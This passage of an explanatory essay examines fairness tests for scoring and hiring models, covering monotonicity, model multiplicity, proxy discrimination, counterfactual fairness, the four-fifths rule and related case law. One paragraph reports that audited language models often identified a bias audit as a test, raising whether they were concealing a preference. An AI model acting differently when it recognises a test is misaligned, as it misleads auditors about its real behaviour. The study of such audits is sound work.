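Language models have no such guarantee either. Castleman and colleagues also made pairs in which one CV had all the relevant qualifications of the other plus one to three more. When the stronger candidate had only one extra qualification, GPT-5 chose that candidate in 83 to 90 percent of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini in only 50 to 59 percent. Most of the errors were refusals to choose. Calling the two candidates equal does not put the stronger one at a disadvantage, so only a preference for the weaker candidate violates "all the more so" as Horty's theory defines it. For software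 engineering jobs, GPT-5 preferred the weaker candidate in about 2 percent of pairs, compared with about 14 percent for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B.

Monotonicity is sometimes legally wrong, but self-defence is not an example of this. Self-defence favours the defendant, so Horty's theory can handle it by listing it as a factor on that side. Killing someone normally leads to a conviction, and *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) uses self-defence to show how one added fact can reverse an outcome.

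The Earned Income Tax Credit, a United States benefit for working people on low incomes, is a counterexample to any rule that higher earnings always help a claim or always hurt it. Someone who earns nothing or $100,000 gets no credit, but someone who earns $15,000 may qualify. A model that has to follow either rule will be wrong at one end of the earnings scale.

The direction of a factor can also depend on another factor. Van Woerkom and colleagues tested artificial data based on a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon devised its rules in 1993. The hospital must be within a certain distance if the spouse is an in-patient, and beyond that distance if the spouse is an out-patient, so no single direction for distance fits. At most 71 percent of the cases were consistent, even though every outcome followed the benefit's rules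 exactly. A tester could fix this by treating distance for in-patients and distance for out-patients as separate factors, but would have to understand the rule first.

### Equally good models

The lender could have used a different formula, such as

$$s' = 340 + 4I - 4D - 50M + 12J$$

with the same threshold of 400. It gives Ana 406 points and Ben 402, so the lender would approve both. Suppose the two formulas predict defaults equally well. Both are repeatable and monotonic, and Ben was refused only because the lender happened to choose the first. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

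Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two ways to measure it. They start with the model in use, $h_0$, and the set $S_\epsilon$ of all models of the same type whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set disagrees with $h_0$. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose result would change if the lender switched to a single other model in the set:

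$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)] \qquad\qquad \delta = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)]$$

Here $\alpha$ is ambiguity, $\delta$ is discrepancy, $n$ is the number of people, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two models disagree and 0 otherwise.

In a small example from the paper, 100 people fall into four groups of 25. Each of four models is wrong about a different group, so all four are 75 percent accurate. Any two models disagree about 50 people, which makes the discrepancy 50 percent. But whichever model is used, every person would get a different answer from at least one of the others, so ambiguity is 100 percent.

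Accuracy limits discrepancy because when two models give opposite yes-or-no predictions, one of them must be wrong. The models therefore cannot disagree about more people than the total number of errors they make. If the lender's model is wrong for 10 percent of applicants and a rival is wrong for 11 percent, they disagree about at most 21 percent.

On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues allowed rival models to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the best. Discrepancy was 17 percent and ambiguity was 44 percent, even though they considered only simple models that add up weighted factors. In the dissertation *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), A. Feder Cooper instead trained many models on different samples of the same data. For about 20 percent of people in the COMPAS data, these models split almost evenly between the two possible predictions.

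Three language models in *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) also reached different final judgments on 39 percent of CVs. This is weaker evidence of multiplicity because nobody established that the three were equally good at the task.

These measures depend on choices that the law does not make. A tolerance of two points instead of one can only raise ambiguity, and no statute defines "equally good". For models that output a risk score, someone also has to decide how far apart two scores must be to conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that the answer may differ between medicine and criminal justice. It also gives ambiguity a practical meaning, as the share of cases a company would have to leave undecided if it wanted to avoid every decision that depends on the choice of model. At 44 percent, staff would have to decide nearly half the cases themselves. Companies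 can also use this freedom to pick a model with smaller gaps between groups, as Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) discuss in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*

### When arbitrariness wrongs someone

Ben could complain that his refusal was arbitrary, since an equally good formula would have approved him. The lender could reply that it had to choose some rule and applied it to everyone. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that this reply is good enough for a single lender, but not when the same rule governs a whole market.

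Creel and Hellman consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and conclude that the most plausible complaint is that a decision does not serve the decision-maker's own aims. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is arbitrary in this sense. But to object on this ground, a rejected applicant would have to claim that the employer owed them a duty to pursue its own interests competently, and it is hard to see why an employer would owe applicants that. Creel and Hellman make exceptions for employers who promised to use other criteria and for decisions based on reasons that are wrong in themselves, such as race.

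They answer the appeal to like cases similarly. People are alike only relative to some purpose, so the only fault in a rule that separates two equally good workers is that it serves its purpose badly. On this view, Ben has even less to complain about than the person without purple shoelaces, because both formulas serve the lender equally well.

Their conclusion changes when decisions are made at scale. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will refuse about one good applicant in ten billion. If they all use the same model, all ten will refuse one in ten. Being shut out of credit is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule provides none. Buying models from different companies is not enough to prevent this, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

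This seems a convincing reply to the claim that any single consistent rule is good enough. It matters in practice because many lenders rely on the same few credit agencies, such as SCHUFA in Germany. Creel and Hellman's remedies include adding some randomness to decisions so that the same people aren't rejected everywhere, but a lender that did this would deliberately fail a repeatability test.

Marx and colleagues are more sympathetic to Ben. They think people whose results depend on the choice of model should be able to contest those results and have a say in the choice. Creel and Hellman's argument also applies only where the law doesn't specify who should be chosen, which it does for benefits. If a statute entitles Ben to a payment, a benefits agency wrongs him by refusing it, even if no other agency uses the model.

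A consistent model can still be unlawful. Suppose the lender takes 20 points off every woman's score. Ana would get 380 points every time. Similar people would still get similar scores, as long as the distance measure counts sex as a difference. The formula would be monotonic if the lender listed being a man as a strength, much as van Woerkom and colleagues listed it as a factor towards reoffending because the two were associated in the data. If the lender's records reflect years of worse treatment of women, every equally accurate model might even include the same penalty. Regulation B would still forbid the penalty, because a lender may not count an applicant's sex against her.

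## Different treatment because of a protected characteristic

Anyone who reads a formula that takes 20 points off every woman's score can see the penalty. It is harder to tell whether a model treats people differently because of their sex or race when neither appears in the formula. Researchers have proposed four main properties to test for this, but none matches court rulings in every case.

### What the law means by different treatment

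In the United States, disparate treatment is intentional discrimination on the basis of a protected characteristic. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviews 15 legal actions over algorithms. In one fairly plain example, a federal agency alleged that recruiting software at iTutor, a tutoring company, rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled.

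Discrimination can be intentional without being hostile. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled against Johnson Controls, a battery manufacturer that barred fertile women from jobs with lead exposure, even though the company said it wanted to protect their future children. A lender that adds sex to its formula only to improve its predictions therefore discriminates intentionally. But knowing that a neutral rule will hurt one group does not by itself establish intent. Massachusetts gave veterans priority for state jobs when more than 98 percent of its veterans were men. In 1979 the Court held that this was constitutional because legislators had acted "in spite of" the effect on women, not because of it.

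Direct discrimination in EU law does not require intent. Claimants can compare themselves with a hypothetical person, because the Race Equality Directive, which Meding quotes, also covers how someone else "would be treated". Weerts (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, points out that direct discrimination generally cannot be justified, so a company can't defend itself by proving that its model is accurate.

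British courts applied a similar rule in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went to a council swimming pool that was free for people of state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men, so only Mr James had to pay. The Court of Appeal found no sex discrimination, because the council's reason was to help pensioners. The House of Lords, then the highest court, disagreed, holding that the council's motive was irrelevant because Mr James would have swum free but for his sex.

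### Leaving the characteristic out

The simplest property is that the model does not use the characteristic as an input. An auditor can check this by reading the list of inputs, and Regulation B comes close to requiring it for race and sex. But a model could pass this test and still set the pool's prices by pension status, reject pregnant job applicants, or infer people's race from their postcodes and purchases.

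Deleting the characteristic can also make inequality worse. Suppose a lender has records on 100 men and 100 women and approves any group in which at least 80 percent repay:

| Years in current job | Men | Women | Men who repay | Women who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more | 60 | 30 | 90% | 90% |
| Two to four | 20 | 20 | 70% | 85% |
| Less than two | 20 | 50 | 60% | 60% |

If the lender uses sex to predict repayment, it approves everyone in the top row and the women in the middle row, which is 60 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women. If it deletes sex, the middle row becomes a single group of 40 people, of whom 31 (77.5 percent) repay, so the lender refuses them all. Women's approval rate falls to 30 percent, and the gap grows from 10 points to 30. If men and women in the middle row had repaid equally often, sex would have added nothing to the prediction, and deleting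 it would have left the gap unchanged.

Regulation B forbids the lender to use sex even though using it would benefit women. In 2011, the EU Court of Justice similarly ended an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Young women had often paid less for car insurance because they had fewer accidents.

### Changing only the characteristic

A flip test checks for individual fairness, as Ramadan and colleagues define it, by changing only the characteristic. If $a$ and $a'$ are two groups and $x$ is everything else in the application, the property is

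$$f(x, a) = f(x, a') \quad \text{for every } x$$

For a points formula, this test is no better than reading the list of inputs. It is much more useful for a language model that reads whole CVs, because a CV has no single field for sex that an employer could delete. An auditor can instead change the name and pronouns.

The flip test gives the wrong answer for pregnancy. If a model rejects a woman because she is pregnant, and an auditor changes her sex but leaves "pregnant" in place, the model still rejects the application, so the test finds no discrimination. The United States Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1976, when it allowed General Electric to exclude pregnancy from its disability benefits because the plan separated pregnant women from non-pregnant people, who included women. Congress overturned this in 1978 by writing pregnancy into the definition of sex discrimination. In 1990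 the EU's Court of Justice held, without a new statute, that a Dutch employer had directly discriminated against a Ms Dekker by refusing to hire her because she was pregnant. It reasoned that employers can refuse only women on that ground.

### Inputs that act as substitutes

A stricter property is that no input acts as a substitute, or proxy, for the characteristic. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a proxy as a quantity the model calculates that is strongly associated with the characteristic and strongly influences the output, both of which can be measured. Weerts proposes a similar pair of legal tests for direct discrimination, called "proxy capacity" and "proxy use".

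The definition covers quantities inside the model as well as its inputs, which matters because a model can combine inputs to identify race more accurately than any one of them does. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are Black and half are white. Postcode alone identifies an applicant's race correctly 80 percent of the time, and so does purchase history, with independent errors. The two agree for 68 percent of applicants, and when they agree they are right 94 percent of the time. If the lender counted only inputs that were at least 90 percent accurate as substitutes for race, it would clear both and miss that the model could combine them.

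Strength of association can also be the wrong measure. Suppose 1,000 people use the Eastleigh pool, with 360 men and 360 women under 60, 40 of each sex aged 60 to 64, and 100 of each sex aged 65 or over. Someone who guessed each swimmer's sex from their pension status would be right only 54 percent of the time. Pension status is a weak proxy by that measure, but the House of Lords still found direct discrimination because the law defined pension age by sex, so pension status matched sex exactly between 60 and 64. Weerts describes such a proxy as "inextricably linked" to the characteristic, and an auditor would find the link by reading the pensions statute rather than by calculating a correlation.

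Postcodes are less clear, because no law assigns people to districts by race. In 2015 the Court of Justice considered the case of CHEZ, an electricity company that had placed meters out of reach, six or seven metres up, in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the residents, and left a Bulgarian court to decide whether it had. A trained model might put weight on the district simply because living there predicted unpaid bills, in which case there may be no such reason to find.

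United States credit law now depends even more explicitly on intent. The CFPB's 2026 commentary, as quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, covers neutral criteria only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". On that reading, a lender is probably not liable if its model reconstructs race without anyone having planned it.

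In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) argues that the United States has no clear legal test for proxies and suggests choosing the model with the "weakest total proxy power". If two models predict repayment equally well and only one uses postcodes, the lender should use the one without them. Fagan admits that the choice is harder when the models' results differ.

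### The 2019 housing proposal

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) tried to make the no-substitutes property a legal defence. HUD (2019) proposed that companies sued over a model's unequal effects could defeat the claim by showing that the model's inputs were not substitutes for a protected characteristic and that the model predicted risk or served another valid objective. They could also defeat it by showing that a recognised outside company was responsible for the model, or that a neutral expert had approved it. HUD argued that models can extend credit to people who have struggled to get it, and that companies needed guidance because these cases are complex.

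In *Comments to the Department of Housing and Urban Development on Disparate Impact*, Rieke, Koepke and Janardan (2019) objected that a model can produce unequal results without any such input, through interactions between inputs or through unrepresentative training data. They added that HUD had not defined a "close proxy", so judges would have to settle statistical questions on which even experts disagreed. HUD made this worse when it suggested that a claimant could rebut the defence by showing that an input was "correlated with a protected class", which is true of almost any input if the dataset is large enough. The digital rights group EFF complained that the defences would end a lawsuit outright, when a court should treat the use of an algorithm as one factor among others.

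HUD (2020) dropped the three proposed defences as "unnecessarily broad" and called it premature to address algorithms more directly. The final rule instead let a company defend a predictive model by showing that it was accurate. For example, a lender could show that approved borrowers from a protected group defaulted at least as often as similar borrowers outside it, which would suggest that the lender had not held them to a stricter standard. New America's *HUD's New Rule Paves the Way for Rampant Algorithmic Discrimination* criticised this defence too.

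The rule never took effect. In October 2020 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended it, writing that its changes ran "the risk of effectively neutering disparate impact liability" (quoted by The Habitat Group). HUD (2023) then reinstated its 2013 rule, which had no special defences for algorithms. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove its disparate impact rules and leave the subject to the courts. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, so judges may have to decide what counts as a substitute without a federal definition.

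### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed the most demanding of the four properties in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A model has it if each person would have received the same output had they belonged to another group, taking into account everything else about them that would then have been different. Let $A$ be the characteristic, $X$ the other inputs, $\hat{Y}$ the model's output, and $U$ the background facts about a person that the characteristic does not affect. For every output $y$ and every other group $a'$,

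$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big)$$

The arrow means setting the characteristic to this value and recalculating whatever depends on it. This requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how some variables affect others.

Suppose such a model sets annual income, in thousands of dollars, at 40 plus $U$, plus another 8 for men. The applicant with 375 points is a woman who earns $45,000, so her $U$ is 5. If she had been a man, she would have earned $53,000. If nothing else about her changed, she would have scored 415 and the lender would have approved her. The formula is therefore not counterfactually fair, although sex is not an input.

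The lender could fix this by subtracting $8,000 from every man's income before scoring it. But it would then have to ask for each applicant's sex, and a man would score 40 points lower than a woman with the same data. The corrected formula fails the flip test and violates Regulation B. The lender could instead drop every input that sex affects, but that might leave very little information for scoring applicants.

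| Property | Pension age | Pregnancy | Race worked out from postcode and purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not an input | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Flip test | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No substitutes | Pass by strength of association, fail by legal definition | Fail, since only women can be refused for it | Fail if the auditor checks combinations |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fail | Fail | Fail if the causal model links race to where people live and shop |
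| Legal result | Direct discrimination | Sex discrimination in the US and EU | Depends on intent in the US, unsettled in the EU |

Counterfactual fairness is the only one of the four that flags both pension age and pregnancy without special treatment. However, it is too broad, because it can also flag a rule about income, which a court would normally regard as neutral. The court would then ask whether the rule's unequal effects were justified, which is a separate legal question. The result also depends on the causal model, and different causal models can fit the same data equally well.

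### Whether race or sex can be switched

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, and the philosopher Lily Hu reject the idea behind these comparisons. Kohler-Hausmann set out the objection for race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), and the two extended it to sex in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

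1. To measure the effect of race on a decision, we must be able to change a person's race while holding fixed whatever race does not cause.
2. Race is a social category. Being Black in the United States partly consists in occupying a certain position in society, which involves where people live, how institutions treat them and what others expect of them.
3. These facts are parts of race rather than effects of it. We can no more change race and keep them than we can turn a chess bishop into a rook that still moves diagonally.
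4. So the comparison does not isolate an effect of race. To call a decision discriminatory, we need a moral judgement about what the category means and how it is fair to treat the people in it.

The usual reply to the objection that race can't be switched is that experimenters can change what a decision-maker sees without changing the person. In a 2004 field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Greiner and Rubin argued in 2011 that perceived race can therefore be studied as a cause. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show what a change of name represents, since a name may also suggest a person's class or age, and experimenters rely on their knowledge of society to choose names and to decide which CVs count as equivalent.

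Courts also make these comparisons, as the House of Lords did for Mr James. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court described the method as changing "one thing at a time", but the justices disagreed about what that one thing was. The employer had dismissed a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman who was also attracted to men, and found sex discrimination. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought that this changed both sex and sexual orientation, and that the right comparison was with a woman attracted to women. The word "sex" doesn't determine which facts to hold fixed, which supports Kohler-Hausmann and Hu.

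Their objection seems strongest against counterfactual fairness, which requires equations for how someone's whole life would have gone if, for example, their race had been different. It is much weaker against a test that only edits a person's file, such as by changing the name on a CV. Whichever account of race is correct, an employer's software should not reject a CV because the name has changed.

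### Language models and changed names

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran such a test on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements and made four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

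GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names, compared with a gap of 1.6 points in a recent field experiment with large US employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of twelve later models favoured women.

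These averages do not show how often a name changed the decision. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443. Llama 3.1 8B treated them differently in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. Every model therefore failed the strict flip test, including those with no significant average gap. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race. An auditor could check by swapping one white-sounding name for another and counting how many decisions change.

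In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white names and Black, Hispanic or Asian names, or between men's and women's names, remained significant after correction. In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names about 0.05 points higher than those with white names, too small a difference to remain significant.

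To check that they could have detected a bias, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings. They recovered the larger gaps reliably but not the smallest. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, an effect about as large as that of any name. When four applications were identical apart from the names, the models always ranked them equal. When asked what the request was for, the models usually called it a fairness or bias test. But they also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings that mixed candidates of different quality, which the models rarely recognised as tests.

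The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The average gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions in Vohra and Ravikiran's study was probably within half a point of zero, and most of the recent models in Gao and colleagues' study had gaps of about one point or less. Only one model, Qwen3.5, appears in both.

The choice of signal may matter more. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts to compare different ways of indicating the same group. The size and even the direction of the measured bias varied with the signal. An employer therefore cannot rely on a test that changes only names to indicate race if its software also reads about applicants' clubs, schools and languages.

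### Using race to build a model that ignores it

A lender might train twenty formulas that predict default equally well, compare the approval rates of Black and white applicants under each, and adopt the one with the smallest gap. Race is not an input to the formula, and two applicants with the same data always get the same score. Chien and colleagues cite legal scholars who disagree about whether race-aware methods like this are themselves disparate treatment.

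The case against the lender rests on why it chose the formula. A white applicant whom another of the twenty formulas would have approved can argue that he lost a loan because of a decision about race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had done well. HUD (2026) made a related argument in August 2026, when it proposed removing disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal housing money, arguing that liability for unequal outcomes pushes organisations into racial balancing, which the Constitution forbids.

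Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) defends the lender's approach. New Haven threw out the results of an exam that firefighters had already studied for and passed, whereas nobody has a claim to a formula that the lender has not yet adopted. The Court also stated in *Ricci* that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Kim's argument is stronger when twenty formulas are equally good, because the lender did not depart from a single correct one. Her reading of *Ricci* seems the better one, but that case concerned an exam, and a court could still treat a formula chosen for its racial results differently.

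The legal risk probably depends on what the lender does with the data. Measuring gaps between groups is the safest use. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the CFPB has signalled that lenders may still look for proxies and monitor outcomes by group. Setting a lower threshold for one race is the riskiest use. In employment tests, Title VII has expressly banned different cut-off scores by race or sex since 1991.

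Training methods that reward a model for equal outcomes fall in between, and they can reintroduce proxies. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) showed this with simulated hiring data in which women had less work experience than men. A method that used sex only during training produced a model that favoured long hair, which was irrelevant to the job. The model raised the selection rate for women overall, but it also helped long-haired men and penalised short-haired women. It did not take sex as an input, but an auditor checking for proxies would have found hair length.

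All these methods require data on race or sex. The EU AI Act allows some use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally forbids US lenders to ask applicants about their race, so lenders that want to test their models often estimate it from surnames and addresses.

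## Unequal outcomes between groups

An auditor who knows or can estimate each applicant's race or sex can count how often a model favours each group. In the United States, a gap between groups can start a disparate impact case even if nobody intended to discriminate. The gap takes minutes to calculate, but it is harder to decide whom to count and how large the gap must be before the company has to justify it.

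### The three steps of a case

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A rejected applicant must show that a particular practice, such as an aptitude test or a scoring model, causes a disparity between groups. The employer must then prove that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice that lacked the adverse effect, as Mondaq's *EEOC to close investigations of disparate impact discrimination* explains.

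Selection rates matter mainly at the first step. A model that selects half as many women as men may still be lawful, and an employer whose model shows no disparity never has to defend it at this kind of trial, however badly it predicts job performance.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known test for a disparity comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted them in 1978 together with the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission. The agencies "generally" regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths (80 percent) of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024). If an employer interviews 60 percent of white applicants, 54 percent of Asian applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, the impact ratios (each rate divided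 by the highest) are 1, 0.9 and 0.75, and only the ratio for Black applicants is below four-fifths.

The same paragraph contains exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and could be due to chance, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual mix of applicants. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at results from other employers who used the same test in the same way. If an employer kept no records, the agencies may infer adverse impact if it has fewer workers from a group than would be expected from the local labour market.

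The Guidelines also contain a "bottom line" rule, under which the agencies usually take no action over individual stages of a hiring process if the whole process shows no adverse impact. The Supreme Court rejected this as a defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut had used a written exam to decide which employees it would consider for promotion, and 54 percent of Black candidates passed, compared with 80 percent of white candidates. The state then promoted 23 percent of the original Black candidates and 14 percent of the white ones. The final result favoured Black candidates as a group, but the Court held that those who had failed the exam could still sue. A company that uses a model to screen CVs before human interviews therefore needs to test the model separately for adverse impact.

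### From a rule of thumb to a metric

In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues turned the four-fifths rule into a mathematical definition. Let $C$ be the decision, and let $X$ be 1 for members of the majority group and 0 for everyone else. A dataset has disparate impact if

$$\frac{\Pr(C = \text{yes} \mid X = 0)}{\Pr(C = \text{yes} \mid X = 1)} \le 0.8$$

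*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) describes how a figure that agencies generally accept as evidence of disparate impact has become its definition. The formula applies to any decision, although the Guidelines cover only employment, and it leaves out exceptions and the employer's justification. It also compares two groups instead of several, and divides by the majority's rate instead of the highest group's.

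That last pair of changes can hide a large disparity. Suppose 600 white, 200 Asian and 200 Black people apply for a job, and a model selects 50, 65 and 35 percent of them, respectively. The combined selection rate for Asian and Black applicants is 50 percent, the same as for white applicants, so the formula gives a perfect 1. Under the Guidelines, the impact ratio is 0.54 for Black applicants (35 divided by 65) and 0.77 for white applicants (50 divided by 65), both below four-fifths.

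Watkins and colleagues show how to fix this part by comparing every group with the most successful one and reporting the lowest ratio. They still want computer scientists to stop calling the result "disparate impact", because users may think they have checked whether they are obeying the law.

Popular software encourages that belief. Six of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues examined in 2022 suggested an 80 percent threshold. The documentation for one of them, Audit-AI, called it "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", but Chien and colleagues quote the EEOC itself as calling the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Another of the six, Aequitas, also applied the threshold to measures such as false positive rates, for which it has no legal basis. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but at least one data scientist who used it took the 80 percent figure from a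 rival toolkit.

Watkins and colleagues go too far when they call the ratio "irrelevant" to a court's finding. Courts give more weight to significance tests, but some judges also consider the ratio, and it measures the size of the gap, which those tests don't. But the paper is right on its main point, that neither a ratio of 0.79 nor one of 0.81 proves whether an employer broke the law.

### Whom to count

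To calculate a hiring model's selection rates, a tester has to choose which people to count in the denominator. The obvious choice is everyone who applied, but this misses people whom the employer discouraged from applying. Watkins and colleagues give the example of the fire service in Brooklyn. An investigator could compare the proportion of women among its firefighters with the proportion in Brooklyn, where they work, or in all of New York City, from which the service recruits.

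The choice of comparison group can decide a case. Hazelwood, a suburban school district near St. Louis, hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15 (3.7 percent) were Black. Black teachers made up 5.7 percent of teachers in the surrounding county, or 15.4 percent if the city of St. Louis was included. In 1977 the Supreme Court noted that the shortfall was less than two standard deviations without the city and more than six with it. A standard deviation is the typical size of random variation, and courts often treat a gap of more than two as unlikely to be chance. The government had accused Hazelwood of intentional discrimination, but the statistical problem is the same in a disparate impact case.

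National statistics are easy to find but may not represent the people qualified for a particular job. The technology company NTT Data withdrew job offers from two Black applicants because they had felony convictions. The men sued, citing figures that showed higher conviction rates among Black Americans. In 2020 a federal appeals court dismissed their case because those figures might not hold among people with the education the jobs required.

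An auditor should report which population they used and why. A company can also make this choice by accident when it prepares the data. If it deletes incomplete applications before sending its records to the auditor, and the form's design led more women than men to give up partway, the calculation will leave those women out.

### Chance, size and rare refusals

Suppose an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The impact ratio is 0.6, far below four-fifths. An auditor can use Fisher's exact test to check whether chance could explain the gap. The test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the eight places were handed out at random among the twenty applicants. An even split of four each would happen 35 percent of the time, and every other split is at least as uneven as the real one. The p-value is therefore 0.65, so the gap is no evidence that the employer's method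 favours men.

Small samples often fail the four-fifths rule by chance. If an employer tossed a fair coin to decide whether to select each of 10 men and 10 women, there would be a 56 percent chance that one group's selection rate fell below four-fifths of the other's. With 1,000 of each, this would almost never happen. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) likewise found in simulations that the rule often signalled adverse impact when the underlying groups did not differ. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* also found that the rule missed many real disparities.

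Significance tests have the reverse weakness. Suppose a large employer selects 50 percent of 10,000 men and 48 percent of 10,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.96, but the p-value is about 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women selected at the same rates, the p-value would be about 0.37, even though the model could be identical. A company that processes millions of applications will find that almost any difference is statistically significant, which is evidence that the difference is real but not that it is large enough to matter.

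The ratio can also mislead when almost everyone succeeds. If a bank's fraud check clears 98 percent of men and 96 percent of women, the impact ratio is 0.98, but women are twice as likely to be blocked (4 percent compared with 2 percent). The four-fifths rule compares only the rates of the favourable outcome, and there is no mathematical reason to choose those over the rates of the unfavourable one.

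| People selected | Impact ratio | Gap in percentage points | p-value | Refusal rate, women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 men, 3 of 10 women | 0.60 | 20 | 0.65 | 1.4 times |
| 5,000 of 10,000 men, 4,800 of 10,000 women | 0.96 | 2 | 0.005 | 1.04 times |
| 980 of 1,000 men, 960 of 1,000 women | 0.98 | 2 | 0.009 | 2 times |

A real case closely resembles the last row. The Boston police tested officers' hair for cocaine and dismissed many of those who tested positive. Over eight years, about 1.3 percent of tests on Black employees were positive, compared with 0.3 percent of tests on white employees. Both groups passed about 99 percent of the time, so the impact ratio was close to 1. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court held that because the difference was statistically significant, the officers did not also have to prove it was large in practical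 terms. Other courts have required more than statistical significance, and the EEOC's own text also refers to practical significance. If an auditor reports both rates, the number of people in each group and a p-value, rather than only a ratio, courts applying either standard can use the result.

### Metrics in New York and Colorado

New York City has gone furthest in writing the impact ratio into law. Under its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated tool to screen job candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The city's rules require the auditor to divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group, for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2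 percent of the data. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with the law, although the published figure may give a rejected candidate useful evidence for a Title VII case.

For tools that produce a score, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be a poor guide to who gets the job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each score above the median, and the employer interviews the top 20. The official impact ratio is 1 even if 16 of those 20 are men, which would make women only a quarter as likely as men to get an interview. A better rule would use the employer's actual threshold, at least where there is one.

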